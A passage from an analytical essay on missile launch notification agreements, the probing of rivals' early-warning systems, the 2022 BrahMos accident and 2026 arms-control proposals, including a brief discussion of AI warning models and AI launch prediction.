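The example assumes that an attacker would never announce its first missiles as a test. If crews suspect that it might, a notice is less reassuring and its absence is less alarming. The two launches a year that China and Russia may leave unannounced weaken the agreement as a barrier to probing, but they also give crews an innocent explanation for a missing notice.

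A recent accident shows how suspicion can grow when nobody explains an unexpected missile. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace and crashed. The notification agreement did not cover cruise missiles. India did not use its hotlines to Pakistan and acknowledged the accident only 48 hours later. Some Pakistani leaders still maintain that the launch was a deliberate provocation or a test, according to Alberque and colleagues.

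Pakistan did not attack in response, so the case is stronger evidence of lasting distrust than of immediate danger. It also suggests that a quick explanation may matter as much as advance notice. India could not have announced an accident beforehand, but it could have telephoned while Pakistani officers were still working out what had happened.

There is little direct evidence on whether notification deters probing. Alberque and colleagues know of no reported disruption to the 1988 agreement since it began. The agreement may discourage unannounced launches, or neither side may ever have wanted to probe the other with a long-range missile.

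### Reasons not to probe

A state might leave a rival's warning system alone even if no treaty required it. The rival could respond with probes of its own, which the first state would then have to tell apart from an attack. If the rival noticed a probe, it would also learn which part of its system interested the first state. It could then retrain or replace that part, making the findings worthless, or leave it unchanged and feed the first state misleading reactions.

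Ordinary missile tests are a safer source of information. A state that has announced a test can still watch which radars its rival switches on. The rival also learns something, because it knows when to point its sensors at the missile. China has avoided a notification agreement with the United States, possibly because it fears that notices would help American intelligence in this way. But in September 2024 it notified the United States and several other countries before its first test of an intercontinental missile over the Pacific since 1980.

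Announced tests are safer than probes but cannot fully replace them. Crews may behave differently when they expect a launch. If a warning model receives launch notices along with its sensor data, its response to an announced missile may reveal little about how it would classify an unannounced one. A state planning a surprise attack would value that information most, so announced tests are least likely to satisfy the state its rival has most reason to fear.

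Restraint can also fade when officials change, as it did in the United States between the end of the "ferret" flights into foreign airspace and the approaches of 1981.

### Proposals in 2026

Alberque and colleagues recommend that Presidents Trump and Xi build on China's 2024 notice and revive a working group on crisis communication. They think Russia would almost certainly reject a three-way notification agreement, because it insists that France and Britain join any nuclear talks that go beyond the two largest powers. They also suggest adding cruise missiles to the Hague Code and using AI to predict launches by comparing hazard notices for ships and aircraft with known launches. Such a tool could help crews recognise a routine test, but they might become too suspicious of any launch it failed to predict.

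In August 2026 the United States and 40 other states called on countries to give at least a day's notice before launching intercontinental missiles, submarine missiles or space rockets, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). In *США, Україна та ще 39 країн закликали заздалегідь інформувати про пуски балістичних*, Shulha reported that Ukraine had joined the call and pointed to Russia's unannounced tests of the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. But the call does not cover cruise missiles, so Russia could accept it and still test the Burevestnik without notice.

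Russia's foreign ministry rejected US calls to give notice of missile launches and said that Russia did not consider itself among the states addressed, according to Vedomosti's *МИД заявил о несостоятельности призывов США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). The ministry may have had in mind the notices Russia already sends under the 1988 agreement.

Political relations were poor in any case. Earlier that month, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source who said that the two countries had no dialogue on arms control and that Moscow saw no point in offering new initiatives. In November, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, where they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war, according to Blinova's (2026) *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article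 for the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Such a statement may make talks easier, but it gives warning crews no information about what to expect.

A pledge not to interfere with nuclear command systems or warning models would cover probes that launch notices don't, but it would be much harder to verify. A state with warning satellites can usually detect a missile that its rival failed to announce, but an intruder in a computer network may leave no trace, or a trace that points to the wrong country. To prove a breach, the victim might have to reveal how it found the intruder. Inspectors who examined a warning model closely enough to rule out tampering could learn its weaknesses. The owner of the sensors might also be unable to distinguish a deliberately misleading signal from noise.

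The pledge could have some value even without inspections. Leaders could cite it when ordering their intelligence agencies to stay out of warning networks, and an agency that wanted to break it would have to consider the political damage if it were caught. But the pledge would also make any intrusion more alarming. Finding a foreign spy in the network would no longer be routine if the rivals had promised to stop, so the victim would urgently need an explanation. The cyber arrangement of 2013 was a step towards a channel for providing one.
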